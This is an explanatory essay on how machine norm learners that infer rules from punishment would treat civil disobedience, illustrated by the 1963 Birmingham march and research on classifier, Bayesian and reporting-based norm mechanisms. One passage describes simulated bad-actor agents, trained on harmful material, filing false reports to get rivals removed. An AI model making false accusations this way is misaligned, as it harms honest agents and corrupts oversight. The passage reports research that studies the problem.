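# Civil disobedience and moral progress as a problem for machines that learn norms from punishment

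## Learning norms from punishment, and the reformers who were punished

Civil disobedience is a public, conscientious breach of law meant to change a law or policy. Writers dispute whether it must also be nonviolent and whether the lawbreaker must accept the punishment. Abolitionists, suffragists and civil-rights protesters practised it, and courts fined and jailed them for acts that most people now judge right. This history poses a problem for artificial agents that learn what a community forbids by watching what its members punish. Such an agent, watching Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963, would have classified a peaceful march against segregation as wrong. The question here is what the agent should conclude from punishment, not whether machines should break rules themselves.

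A norm in force is a rule that a community expects its members to follow and enforces, whether or not the rule is just. A sanction here means a punishment for an act, either a penalty or an expression of disapproval. In everyday English the word can also mean approval, and researchers use it broadly too. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) counts positive, negative and neutral reactions as sanctions, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) includes expressions of approval. Leibo and colleagues also note that a sanction affects everyone who sees or hears about it, not just its target. An onlooker can therefore learn a norm from somebody else's punishment. An enforcement-based learner is an agent built to learn this way, inferring which acts are forbidden from records of which acts people punished.

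Machines that learn norms from punishment would be useful because most norms are unwritten and local. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in a care home, which would have to learn where to walk and when it may change the television channel. The test puts a newcomer into a small simulated community with a hidden rule, where a red X marks anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer has to complete errands without breaking the rule. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the experimenters told it the rule, so the hard part was learning the rule. The models learned mostly from their own punishments and much less from others'.

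Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, ran a similar test in which members of a debating group refuse to share their reasoning with a newcomer who breaks a hidden style rule. The language models copied individual members' quirks along with the enforced rule, and kept doing so when it put them at a disadvantage.

Present systems are thus rather poor at learning norms from enforcement. Both tests also leave out the difficulty that reformers pose. The rules are arbitrary by design, and the newcomer is sanctioned for every violation and for nothing else, so nobody in either test has a reason to protest.

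### The simplest learner

The simplest enforcement-based learner keeps two counts for each kind of act. Let n(a) be the number of times it has observed act a, and k(a) the number of those occasions on which somebody punished it. Then

score(a) = k(a) / n(a)

and the learner marks the act as forbidden when the score passes some threshold, say one half. Suppose it watches a library. It sees forty people whisper and two of them get a glare, so whispering scores 0.05. It sees ten people take phone calls, nine of whom the librarian tells off, so phone calls score 0.9. The learner concludes, correctly, that one may whisper but not telephone.

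The plain fraction is enough to set out the problem, but published methods are more elaborate. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu and colleagues search recorded sequences of events for candidate prohibitions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys Bayesian methods, as well as frequency-based methods that separate what people commonly do from what they reinforce.

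The score depends on how often punishment follows the act, which depends heavily on whether the offender hides. If a city records a thousand burglaries and ninety convictions, burglary scores 0.09. An offence committed in broad daylight, at a time and place announced in advance, will score close to 1. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) notes that learning from signs of violation works well where people regularly break a norm and others explicitly punish them, and is difficult or impossible where nearly everyone complies. Civil disobedience is public and often repeated, and the authorities usually respond to it openly, so it gives this kind of learner about the clearest data available.

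### The Birmingham march

Birmingham was segregated by law as well as custom. It was illegal, for instance, to serve black and white customers at the same food counter. On 3 April 1963 the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led by Martin Luther King Jr., began a campaign there of sit-ins, marches and a boycott of downtown shops. Its local partner was an organisation that the minister Fred Shuttlesworth had founded in 1956. Both men were norm entrepreneurs, people who work to replace an existing norm with a new one and often suffer for it. Shuttlesworth's house was bombed, a mob beat him, and he was jailed eight times. King recalled in *The Birmingham Campaign* that some 250 volunteers had pledged in advance to stay in jail for at least five days.

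A city ordinance required a permit for any parade or public demonstration. The city commission could refuse a permit if it judged that "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it to. On the day the campaign began, Lola Hendricks went to City Hall to ask for a permit. The Commissioner of Public Safety, Eugene "Bull" Connor, told her, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." Two days later he answered a second request by telegram, saying that only the full commission could grant a permit.

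On the evening of 10 April, city officials asked a state judge for an injunction, or court order, against 139 individuals and two organisations. The judge heard only the city's side before issuing the order, which barred mass street parades without a permit. The next day several of the organisers held a press conference, called the order "raw tyranny under the guise of maintaining law and order", and said they would disobey it.

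They marched on Good Friday, 12 April. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham, Ala* (1969), fifty-two people left a church and walked four blocks, mostly two abreast. They kept to the sidewalks, obeyed the traffic signals and did not obstruct other pedestrians. The police then arrested them for parading without a permit. *Good Friday march*, an entry in the local-history wiki Bhamwiki, adds that officers picked up Shuttlesworth at a motel that night and that King was put in solitary confinement, where he began his "Letter from Birmingham Jail". During a second march, on Easter Sunday, people in the crowd threw rocks and injured a newspaperman.

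That weekend led to two separate prosecutions. In one, the city asked the judge to punish the organisers for contempt because they had disobeyed his order. The judge refused to hear their argument that both the order and the ordinance were unconstitutional. He considered only whether he had had the authority to issue the order and whether they had knowingly broken it, and he sentenced each of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine.

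On 12 June 1967 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eight ministers, including King and Shuttlesworth, by five votes to four (*Walker v. Birmingham 388 U.S. 307 (1967)*, an encyclopedia entry). Justice Potter Stewart's majority opinion in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) conceded that the ordinance and the injunction both raised substantial constitutional questions. But it held that the ministers should have taken those questions to the Alabama courts before marching, since "no man can be judge in his own case", however righteous his motives. Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented, writing that Connor was never going to give the ministers a permit and that the city had got round the Constitution by copying a bad ordinance into a court order.

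The other prosecution was for breaking the ordinance itself. An Alabama court sentenced Shuttlesworth to 90 days' hard labour, with 48 more in place of a fine and costs. A state appeals court threw out the conviction, but Alabama's highest court read the ordinance very narrowly and reinstated it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction on 10 March 1969. MTSU's *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham (1969)*, another encyclopedia entry, gives the vote as eight to none, with Justice Thurgood Marshall not taking part. In an opinion also written by Stewart, the Court held that the ordinance as written gave the commission almost unlimited power to forbid demonstrations, and that a person faced with such a licensing law may ignore it and march.

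A learner that took its labels from the highest court's rulings would therefore have marked the march as forbidden in June 1967 and as not forbidden in March 1969, though both rulings concerned the same man on the same four blocks. The rulings are legally consistent, since one concerned disobeying a judge and the other parading without a permit. A learner equipped with legal categories could accept both, but one that sorts acts by what people visibly did could not reconcile them. It is also not obvious that a learner should use the highest court's rulings, because the arrests on the street supply a label as well, and they came years earlier. Neither ruling was about whether the march was morally right. The 1969 decision depended on how much discretion a licensing law may give to officials.

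The fraction is also misleading in this case because the police made one decision that afternoon, to stop the march. If the learner treats each marcher as one observation, it counts that decision fifty-two times and records fifty-two punishments for fifty-two acts, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The score also depends on how the learner describes the act. The ministers offered evidence in court, which Warren took as true for the purposes of the case, that the city clerk routinely issued parade permits to every other group and that only the civil-rights marchers had to go to the full commission. Suppose that in one year other groups held eighteen parades with just a clerk's permit, civil-rights groups held two marches without the commission's approval, and the police broke up only those two marches. "Parading without the commission's approval" then scores 2/20, or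 0.1, which counts as acceptable, while "marching for civil rights without the commission's approval" scores 2/2. The second description better captures the norm in force in Birmingham, which was that black people were not to protest against segregation, but it is a worse guide to conduct. Making the learner more accurate about enforcement therefore makes it rate the marches as less acceptable.

### The argument in four steps

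The difficulty generalises beyond Birmingham:

1. An enforcement-based learner marks punished kinds of act as wrong.
2. Some punished acts were right and helped to start reforms.
3. So the learner marks those acts as wrong.
4. Where the learner's verdicts shape behaviour, reform becomes harder.

Step 2 depends on a moral standard that the punishment records do not contain. Moral progress is a change that makes a society's norms or practices morally better, and a count of arrests cannot show whether a change was an improvement. Few people would now dispute the premise in the case of Birmingham, where the campaign led the city to change its segregation laws and helped bring about the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

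The inference to step 3 is weaker than it looks, because step 1 is about kinds of act and step 3 is about particular acts. The conclusion follows only if the learner cannot exempt a particular march from its verdict on marches of that kind. There is a serious reason not to grant exemptions freely. The U.S. Supreme Court supported its 1967 ruling by citing the case of Kasper, who had campaigned to drive black pupils out of a newly desegregated school in Clinton, Tennessee. A federal court ordered him to stop. He told a crowd that the order did not mean anything, and he too was convicted of contempt. The Court also cited the case of members of a white-supremacist organisation in Alabama who had defied an injunction and then, like the ministers, tried to challenge the ordinance behind it.

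"Disobeying an injunction" therefore describes both King and Kasper. "Principled violation", meaning deliberate rule-breaking by someone who judges the rule or its application to be wrong, very probably describes both too, since Kasper presumably did think desegregation wrong. A learner that excused every sincere lawbreaker would have to excuse Kasper, so one that excuses only King needs a criterion besides sincerity.

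Step 4 applies only if people consult the learner, since otherwise it does no harm to reform. Suppose a city trained one on Birmingham's records and used it to screen parade applications. It would recommend refusing the next civil-rights march, and would keep doing so after most residents had stopped wanting the rule. This outcome is called status quo lock-in, where the learner's verdicts help keep a norm in place after the reasons or the support for it have gone.

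Critics who hold that learning from punishment preserves the status quo accept all four steps. Defenders of norm learning reject step 1 because, on their account, the learner reports only that Birmingham's authorities forbade the march, not that marching was wrong. Proponents of the inferential view also reject step 1, arguing that a better learner would use joint inference, updating its beliefs about both the punished act and the punisher's motives from the same punishment. Those who would identify civil disobedience by its outward signs, using criteria from the philosopher John Rawls and from King, dispute step 3, since a march that shows those signs could escape the verdict on its kind. Others dispute step 3 by having the learner judge whether the rule deserved obedience, the test that would most plainly separate King from Kasper. Those who think punishment has mostly fallen on real wrongdoing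 dispute the weight of step 2 and treat the jailed reformers as rare errors in a generally sound record. Anyone who can show that norms upheld by punishment change anyway can challenge step 4.

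## The objection: learning from punishment preserves the status quo

A learner that misjudged one march would do little harm if later evidence corrected the mistake. Critics of learning from punishment argue that three mechanisms may keep the learner from ever correcting it.

The learner's only label for wrongness is punishment, so it has nothing to check punishment against. Random errors in the records matter little, because occasional wrongful arrests and missed culprits average out over many cases. But Birmingham's police broke up civil-rights marches as a matter of policy. That error is consistent, so it does not average out, and more records would only have made the learner more certain that marching was wrong.

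Punishment also deters people, and an act nobody dares to commit produces no new records. Suppose police have broken up all k marches a learner has observed. The score is then k/k, or 1, and it drops below one half only after more than k further marches go unpunished. If the marches stop, the score stays at 1, even if most residents and most police officers have since changed their minds.

Some learners also punish, and their punishments enter the records that they and others learn from. As a result, a rule that began as one official's preference can gain enforcers who act only because others enforced it before them.

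### The Classifier Norm Model

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, the Classifier Norm Model, in which all three mechanisms can operate. The researchers wanted self-interested agents to cooperate without revealing their rewards to one another; they were not studying reform. The agents move around a simple video game, learn by trial and error which actions earn points, and can punish one another with a "zap" from a short-range beam.

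The game keeps a record of punishment that all agents receive in full. Whenever agent j is within range of agent i, agent i can punish j by zapping it. For each such opportunity, the record contains what agent i saw just beforehand, written c, and a label z, which is 1 if i zapped j and 0 if it did not. Not zapping counts as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to driving, where by their definition a motorist approves of a nearby car at every moment that he does not honk at it.

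Each agent then trains its own classifier, a neural network that takes in a scene c and outputs Ψ(c), the probability that a zap will follow. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss over the M records:

L = −(1/M) Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened. If a zap followed, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. For a scene that occurred n times and drew k zaps, the loss is lowest when Ψ(c) = k/n, which is the simple learner's fraction. The network can also score scenes that weren't in its training data if they resemble scenes that were.

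Zaps are rare, so in practice Vinitsky and colleagues averaged the loss separately over zaps and non-zaps and gave the two averages equal weight. With this weighting, the output exceeds one half whenever a scene draws punishment more often than the average scene does, even if most onlookers do not punish it.

The classifier affects behaviour through a bonus and a penalty. An agent that zaps another gains α points if its classifier put the probability of punishment at one half or more, and loses β points if the classifier put it lower. An agent that does not zap gets neither the bonus nor the penalty. In the main experiments β was twice α, so an agent lost twice as many points for punishing out of line with the group as it gained for punishing in line with it.

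Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifier after 50 million steps of play. (For the berry game described below, their main text gives that figure, but their table of settings gives 100 million.) They did this because once punishment has suppressed an act, new records no longer contain it, and a network trained only on new records may forget how to classify it. The agents kept learning how to act after the freeze, but their estimate of what the group disapproves of could no longer change.

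### Berries and pollution

In the berry game, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if it plants only one colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Planting earns nothing, so each agent does better by eating while others plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who is free-riding. Agents can zap each other. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. If the target is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a time.

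The pollution game has a similar structure. Apples grow faster when the agents clear one of two kinds of pollution and leave the other, but clearing both equally is no better than clearing neither.

The classifier helped in both games. Agents that had it in the berry game brought the leading colour to more than half of the field on average over twenty runs, and their collective return (the group's total points) was higher than that of agents without it. The return also rose significantly over ten runs of the pollution game. These totals already include the points that agents lost by being zapped. The agents did not punish less, since the number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and went up in the pollution game. The gain therefore came from how they directed their punishments. Anyone who raises the objection has to allow for the fact that a learner that follows the group's punishments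 can solve problems that selfish agents cannot.

But some of the berry runs settled on blue, even though every agent preferred another colour. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and to punish free-riders, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the bonus reinforced that norm. In an all-red field, half the agents earn 2 points a berry and half earn 1, for an average of 1.5. In an all-blue field every agent earns 1, so for the same number of berries the group earns a third less and no agent earns more.

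Vinitsky and colleagues also found that agents with the classifier directed more of their punishment at departures from the established colour. Once a run settled on a single colour, it changed little, though the blue runs drifted slightly, perhaps because no agent liked blue. This is fairly good evidence that punishment can keep a pointless rule in place among agents of this kind. It is weaker evidence about injustice, since the blue rule harmed no particular group and benefited no one, and every agent had the same power to punish.

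A designer who checked only accuracy, the usual test of a classifier, would have found little wrong with a blue run. The classifiers' accuracy at predicting zaps rose quickly once the bonus was in place, because the agents adjusted their punishing to match the predictions, and it stayed fairly high after the freeze.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested an unfrozen classifier only in the pollution game. Collective return rose sharply early on, then fell quickly. They could not establish why, but offered two explanations. Agents that were still experimenting may have kept zapping co-operators after free-riding had become rare, so that the classifiers learned to classify co-operation as punishable. Or the classifiers may have forgotten how to classify the suppressed behaviour, which then came back.

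The second explanation complicates the critics' claim about missing data. A learner that keeps a permanent tally, or stops updating, will keep its verdict when new records stop arriving. A network that trains only on recent records may lose it. On this account, Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy for forgetting also exposes the model to status quo lock-in. But forgetting is not much use to reformers, because it erases good rules as readily as bad ones.

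### The march as the model would record it

Suppose agents of this kind had learned from Birmingham's streets in April 1963. One marcher is within reach of 110 people. Ten policemen move against him, and a hundred bystanders do nothing, which counts as approval. The share who punish him is 10/110, or about 0.09, so a classifier trained on the unweighted loss would class the march as acceptable. Now suppose that, over all street scenes, one opportunity in a hundred leads to punishment. Marching then draws punishment about nine times as often as the average act, so with the equal weighting of punished and unpunished cases that Vinitsky and colleagues used, the output rises to about 0.91 and the march is classed as unacceptable. These figures are invented, but they show how much the classification can depend on a technical choice unrelated to marching.

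The rule that silence means approval also favours whoever can punish safely. In the games every agent carries the same beam, but in Birmingham a policeman could arrest a marcher, while a black customer refused service at a lunch counter could do little to the owner without risking arrest. If the customer had a chance to protest but kept quiet out of fear, the model would record him as approving of the refusal. If he had no means of punishing anyone, it would record nothing from him.

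The classifier works from a single still image, so it can learn a norm only if some visible cue accompanies the punished behaviour. In the games, an agent's colour shows what it last did. In Birmingham, the most obvious difference between the marches the police stopped and the parades they allowed would often have been the marchers' race. The classifier could easily have learned to label black people walking in a group as disapproved behaviour, whatever they were doing.

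Suppose the classifier is frozen at the end of that April. The next year, the Civil Rights Act requires restaurants to serve black customers. An agent that stops punishing marchers loses only the bonus, so the old norm may fade. But a new norm against refusing service needs agents who will punish owners for refusing. The frozen classifier learned from a city where hardly anyone punished such refusals, so an agent that began to do so would lose β points each time.

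The fine need not be so heavy. In the main pollution experiments it was 2 points, and an apple was worth 1. Vinitsky and colleagues also set both the bonus and the fine at 0.9, so an agent could gain by defying its classifier to get an apple. Collective return fell only slightly and stayed above that of agents without the classifier. At least in that game, most of the benefit did not depend on penalizing dissent heavily.

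### What later designs changed

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledged that the Classifier Norm Model, an early design, might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms in some games. They counted this as an advantage for simulating human societies, since real societies have such norms too.

*Altared Environments* reused the berry game and displayed the approved colour on an "altar" in the middle of the map. Agents that could consult the altar earned more than agents that had to infer the rule from the rewards for punishing correctly. A posted rule could in principle be changed immediately, which would help where deterrence has left no punishments on record. But the altar showed red throughout, and the paper leaves changing rules to future work.

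*Normative Modules* (2024) gave agents built on language models a way to learn which of several institutions' rules their community enforces, and to disregard the others. Such an agent in Birmingham in 1963 would have followed the city commission over the Constitution. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) concentrated on how agents infer the content of explicit rules. It left open how sanctions motivate agents to comply, so its results do not depend on a bonus for joining in.

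Wynn and colleagues reject a frozen classifier. They regard norms as patterns that can shift within a single interaction, and want an agent to infer them from current reactions when it acts. Such an agent could detect that people had stopped punishing marches, if it learned from acts that go unpunished. Present models are bad at learning from such acts. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the stronger models' inferences about the hidden rule improved for about fifty steps and then levelled off. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule without penalty, and revised its inference only when one of its own moves was penalised.

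Updating in real time would solve the problem of outdated records, if models could do it well. But it would not have helped on Good Friday 1963, when the records were up to date and the police were still making arrests.

Other researchers want machines to take part in punishment. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI agents should, for example, refuse to do business with firms that flout the law. Firms would have less reason to obey democratic laws if machines that never punish replaced human trading partners who do. In response to the worry about lock-in, the essay argues that a group can change its rules without losing order if a public institution, such as a court or legislature, has the authority to classify conduct. The essay's example is that businesses once did not have to serve customers of all races and now do.

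This is a good answer where the people a rule burdens can get a hearing. The essay includes that condition in its account of democracy, which requires the institution to listen and respond to the group's members. Birmingham's commission also had the authority to classify conduct, but Lola Hendricks got only a threat of jail at City Hall.

### Penalties that escalate

A system that increased the penalty for each repeated offence would punish the most committed norm entrepreneurs, such as Shuttlesworth, most severely, and might come to treat them as unreliable in general. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) recommends escalating penalties, but for agents that make false accusations.

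Ye and Steinhardt simulated product marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. The agents had written rules and could report one another for breaking them. Under the simplest mechanism, any report permanently removed the accused agent. Half the agents were bad actors, and many of them filed false reports to get rid of rivals. When the bad actors were models that the researchers trained on unrelated harmful material, the mechanism removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as it removed rule-breakers in the marketing and chatbot settings. An enforcement-based learner that used those removals as its labels would have learned little even about the written rules.

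Ye and Steinhardt's most robust mechanism gives each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that a checker has upheld, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets how severe the penalty is. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check on the accused. With k = 3 and no upheld reports, one rejection cuts the score to 1/3, two to 1/6, and three to 2/21, or about 0.1.

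The formula does not count rule-breaking, so a persistent marcher who never reported anyone would keep a score of 2/3. That score would help him little, because the checker permanently removes a violator once it confirms a report against him. He could not march again and be punished a second time.

The escalation would affect a protester who complained. Suppose Hendricks had reported Birmingham's officials each time they refused a permit. The checker, a small language model that compares the accused's recent conduct with the written rules, would probably have rejected her reports, because the city's ordinance let the commission refuse a permit on grounds as loose as "convenience". After three rejections, another check would have required seven more reports, from her or from people with the same record.

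The mechanism came first or second in 11 of Ye and Steinhardt's 12 test settings. But in those tests they took the rules as given and counted a report as accurate only if the accused had broken one. A complaint that the rule itself is unjust would therefore count as a false report, and a campaigner who kept making it would lose credibility each time.

### Kenward and Sinclair's dilemma

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, make a broader version of the objection that covers any machine that acts or advises using encoded moral values. They argue that commercial pressure will lead engineers to encode what users already believe, because people trust systems that agree with them. Users will then let the machines make moral decisions for them, much as some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma. They will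 also become less inclined to question a system the more often it seems right.

Reformers have historically won over majorities by argument, example and self-sacrifice, and Kenward and Sinclair think these methods largely cannot influence decisions left to a machine. For example, when the Birmingham volunteers pledged to stay in jail, a human onlooker might have asked what cause could be worth that, but a simple enforcement-based learner would have recorded only more punishment.

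They expect prevailing norms to become harder to change as a result, and compare the process to "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules made for masters and servants still applied to employers and employees because later law built on them. Their evidence is mostly such analogies and psychological research on how people justify their own conduct. They present no case in which a machine measurably slowed a moral change. They also admit they cannot say how great the risk is, since few machines were making moral decisions when they wrote.

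The obvious remedy is to encode better values than the prevailing ones, but Kenward and Sinclair concede that this has serious problems of its own. Many different sets of values would count as progress, and the engineers' choice among them would reflect their own outlook. A machine that follows prevailing norms arguably has at least a sort of democratic legitimacy. People might also reject a machine that gave progressive moral advice, because they tend to resent anyone who seems to claim the moral high ground and to discount the views of outsiders. This prediction comes from studies of how people treat one another, as Kenward and Sinclair knew of no research that tested the effect of moral advice from machines.

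An enforcement-based learner has a weak claim to democratic legitimacy because it copies whoever does the punishing. In Birmingham, it would have copied Connor's police, whether or not most residents agreed with them. Unlike a fixed code, it can change its verdicts when enforcement changes. But a designer who corrected the learner by hand to exempt civil-rights marches would be accused of imposing his own values.

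Kenward and Sinclair suggest building systems that support human decisions without computing moral values. A learner that reported only which norms were in force might be such a system, as long as its users did not treat the report as moral advice.

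## The defence: a norm learner should track the norms in force

Defenders of norm learning accept that a machine watching Birmingham in 1963 would have marked the march as forbidden, and they think the machine would have been correct, because Birmingham did forbid it. On their view, a norm learner's job is to find out what a community expects of its members, and people then decide whether to keep those expectations. A travel guide writer does the same job when she warns that a town fines people for drinking in the street, whether or not she approves of the fine.

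The defence depends on the difference between reporting a norm and endorsing it. Arrest records are good evidence for a report such as "Birmingham's police arrest people who march against segregation", but they cannot establish an endorsement such as "People ought not to march against segregation", however many arrests they contain.

Reformers also need accurate reports of the norms in force. The Birmingham volunteers who pledged to stay in jail relied on a forecast of what the police would do. A machine that told them marching was acceptable because it was morally right would have left them unprepared for arrest. Engineers whose machine only reports norms are also less open to the complaint that they are imposing their own progressive values on everyone else.

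### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, present the most developed theory behind this view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They start from conventions, which are behaviours people copy because others already do them, such as answering the phone with "hello". Sanctioning can be a convention too. They call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Strangers throughout a society must share that pattern, so one person who shouts at cyclists does not create a norm.

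To test for a convention, they imagine replacing a fraction f of a person's memories of how people respond to some situation with memories of a different response. If the person becomes more likely to respond the new way as f rises, the person is following precedent. Suppose a policeman arrests marchers only because his colleagues always have. If he remembered colleagues directing traffic around marchers instead, he should make fewer arrests. An officer who would go on making arrests whatever his colleagues did is not following a convention.

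The fraction k(a)/n(a) is not enough to apply this definition, because it omits how many people would have punished the act and whether they were following one another. A learner that applied the theory would therefore give little weight to fifty-two arrests that came from one decision. It would still have trouble identifying norms in a city where many residents were afraid to show disapproval of the authorities, because the theory identifies norms from the sanctions that people actually deliver.

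The definition does not require a norm to be good. Leibo and colleagues deny that "appropriate" corresponds neatly to "morally good", and cite slavery as an arrangement that people once considered appropriate. They also treat moral language as a form of sanctioning. On their account, someone who calls an act immoral asserts that the community disapproves of it and that the norm is important and applies widely. This account does not easily fit what reformers say. "Segregation is immoral" was false as a report of what Alabama's authorities disapproved of in 1963. It makes more sense as an attempt to bring that disapproval about.

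A later essay, *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), goes further and rejects the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics. It borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing together a patchwork quilt rather than seeing a deep truth more clearly. The defence does not depend on this view, which many readers will find hard to accept because it leaves little room for saying that Birmingham's norms were mistaken all along. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can still agree that arrest records are a poor guide to them, and that a machine should claim no more than its records support.

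### Dissent within the theory

In the theory of Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, which identifies norms with existing patterns of punishment, a dissenter can violate one norm while following another. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) states that "rejecting or trying to change certain norms could be normative as well", because people often demand reform out of a sense of what someone like them ought to do. Birmingham's volunteers are a plausible case. The city punished marching, while the movement expected its members to keep their pledges and would presumably have disapproved of anyone who backed out. A learner that kept a separate record for each community could have reported both norms, whereas one that merged the records would have reported the norm of whichever community punished more often.

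Leibo and colleagues think that individuals can do little to change a norm by themselves. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, they argue that this is because a lone dissenter sets one weak precedent against many old ones, whereas a large enough group changes what everybody else sees. They also conjecture that populations tend to maintain their norms and that newcomers adopt them. If newcomers do, a machine that joins a community and learns as people do will take on its norms. Its ability to keep up with reform then depends on how it revises what it has learned. They therefore want AI systems to update continually from approval and disapproval, and want different communities to shape the systems they use.

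### Silly rules

Breaking a harmless rule can bring the same punishment as breaking a vital one. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied what harmless rules do for a group. They call a rule "silly" if it has no direct effect on anyone's material welfare, like one about what colour to wear to a funeral.

In their game, eight agents at a time gather berries of 24 colours. Each berry earns 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent begins to get only 1 point from each berry. The delay makes it very hard for an agent to work out which berry poisoned it. Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

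Köster and colleagues ran three versions. The first had no taboos. The second had a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that ate the berry appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever then hit that agent with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The third version added a taboo on one harmless berry, with the same colour change, gains and losses.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. They avoided it best when both it and the harmless berry were taboo. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one. Some populations with only the taboo on poison relapsed into shooting agents that had done nothing wrong, but no population with both taboos did. Köster and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra violations that the second taboo produced early on, which gave agents more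 chances to learn how to punish and what to expect if they broke a rule.

Each correct punishment lowered the group's total score by a net 20 points, and the silly rule raised that total only in the middle of training. The game supplied the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so the experiment cannot show how a community would acquire a silly rule or get rid of one.

The defence relies on the fact that both taboos carry the same penalty. A learner could not identify the poisonous berry from the punishment records alone, and if it inferred that both berries were harmful, it would be wrong about one of them. Leibo and colleagues suspect that people are in much the same position with their own rules, since breaking an important rule brings the same social punishment as breaking a silly one. A learner can therefore conclude from the records that an act is forbidden in that community,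 but not that it is harmful or wrong.

The result does not justify leaving unjust rules alone. Eating the second berry was harmless, and the taboo hurt only agents punished for breaking it, whereas segregation hurt even people who obeyed it. Practice in enforcement would presumably help agents uphold a cruel rule just as well, though Köster and colleagues did not test one.

### Rules as hypotheses

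Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan built agents whose beliefs about a community's rules are separate from their own goals. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* gather apples beside a river that grows dirty unless somebody cleans it. The possible rules include not taking apples from another agent's territory and paying whoever cleans the river. Each possible rule ν is a hypothesis with a probability P(ν), which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after watching the others:

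new P(ν) ∝ P(observed actions | ν) × old P(ν)

The agent assumes that the others want apples too. It then estimates how likely they would have been to act as they did if they were also following the rule. When somebody passes up an easy gain, that is evidence of a rule.

Suppose a hungry agent would take a neighbour's apple 80% of the time if no rule forbade it, and 10% of the time if one did. The learner starts with a probability of 0.05 that the rule exists. Each time it sees an agent walk past such an apple, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The probability goes to 0.19, then 0.52, 0.83 and 0.96. Each theft multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, so two thefts would bring the probability back down to about 0.25. (The figures are invented.)

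How the agent behaves depends on another quantity as well. For a single rule, the reward it tries to maximise is

R′ = R − P(ν) × C(ν) × v

where R is the reward from its own goals, C(ν) is how much it minds breaking the rule, and v is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 if not. An agent with P(ν) = 0.99 and C(ν) = 0 is almost certain that the community has the rule and is indifferent to breaking it. That is a report with no endorsement at all. In the experiments, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set C high, so their agents obeyed the rules they believed in.

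A new agent watched three experienced agents follow five rules, out of 68 it considered possible, and learned most of the five within 300 steps. Earlier methods that learn by trial and error from punishment need millions of steps. Nobody in these experiments punished anyone, so the method can learn from restraint alone. That would help where deterrence has left no punishments to record, but it would also mislead. If residents stay at home out of fear, they will appear to the learner to accept the rule against marching.

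The newcomer also reported too many rules. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it was confident about were real. Some of the extras were near-duplicates of real ones. Others were accidental. For example, the agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted.

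Language models sometimes separate habits from rules better than this. Li and colleagues took eight hidden norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave every background agent an unrelated habit that carried no sanctions. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight. But the newcomers that Wynn and colleagues tested did copy other members' quirks, so a defender who wants machines to report norms accurately cannot yet assume that they will.

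On this view, changing the rules is a separate task. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) pairs Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's kind of norm learning with contractualist reasoning about what rules the people affected could agree to. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan hope for systems that help people deliberate about their norms and improve them.

### How far the learner lags

A learner that tracks norms correctly will still be out of date for a while after a reform. Suppose it has seen the police break up 1,000 marches in a row, and then the police stop interfering. If it counts every march it has seen, it needs 1,001 undisturbed marches to bring its score below one half. If it counts only the last 100, its score after m undisturbed marches is (100 − m)/100, and it needs 51. With one march a week, the first learner takes about nineteen years to catch up and the second takes about one.

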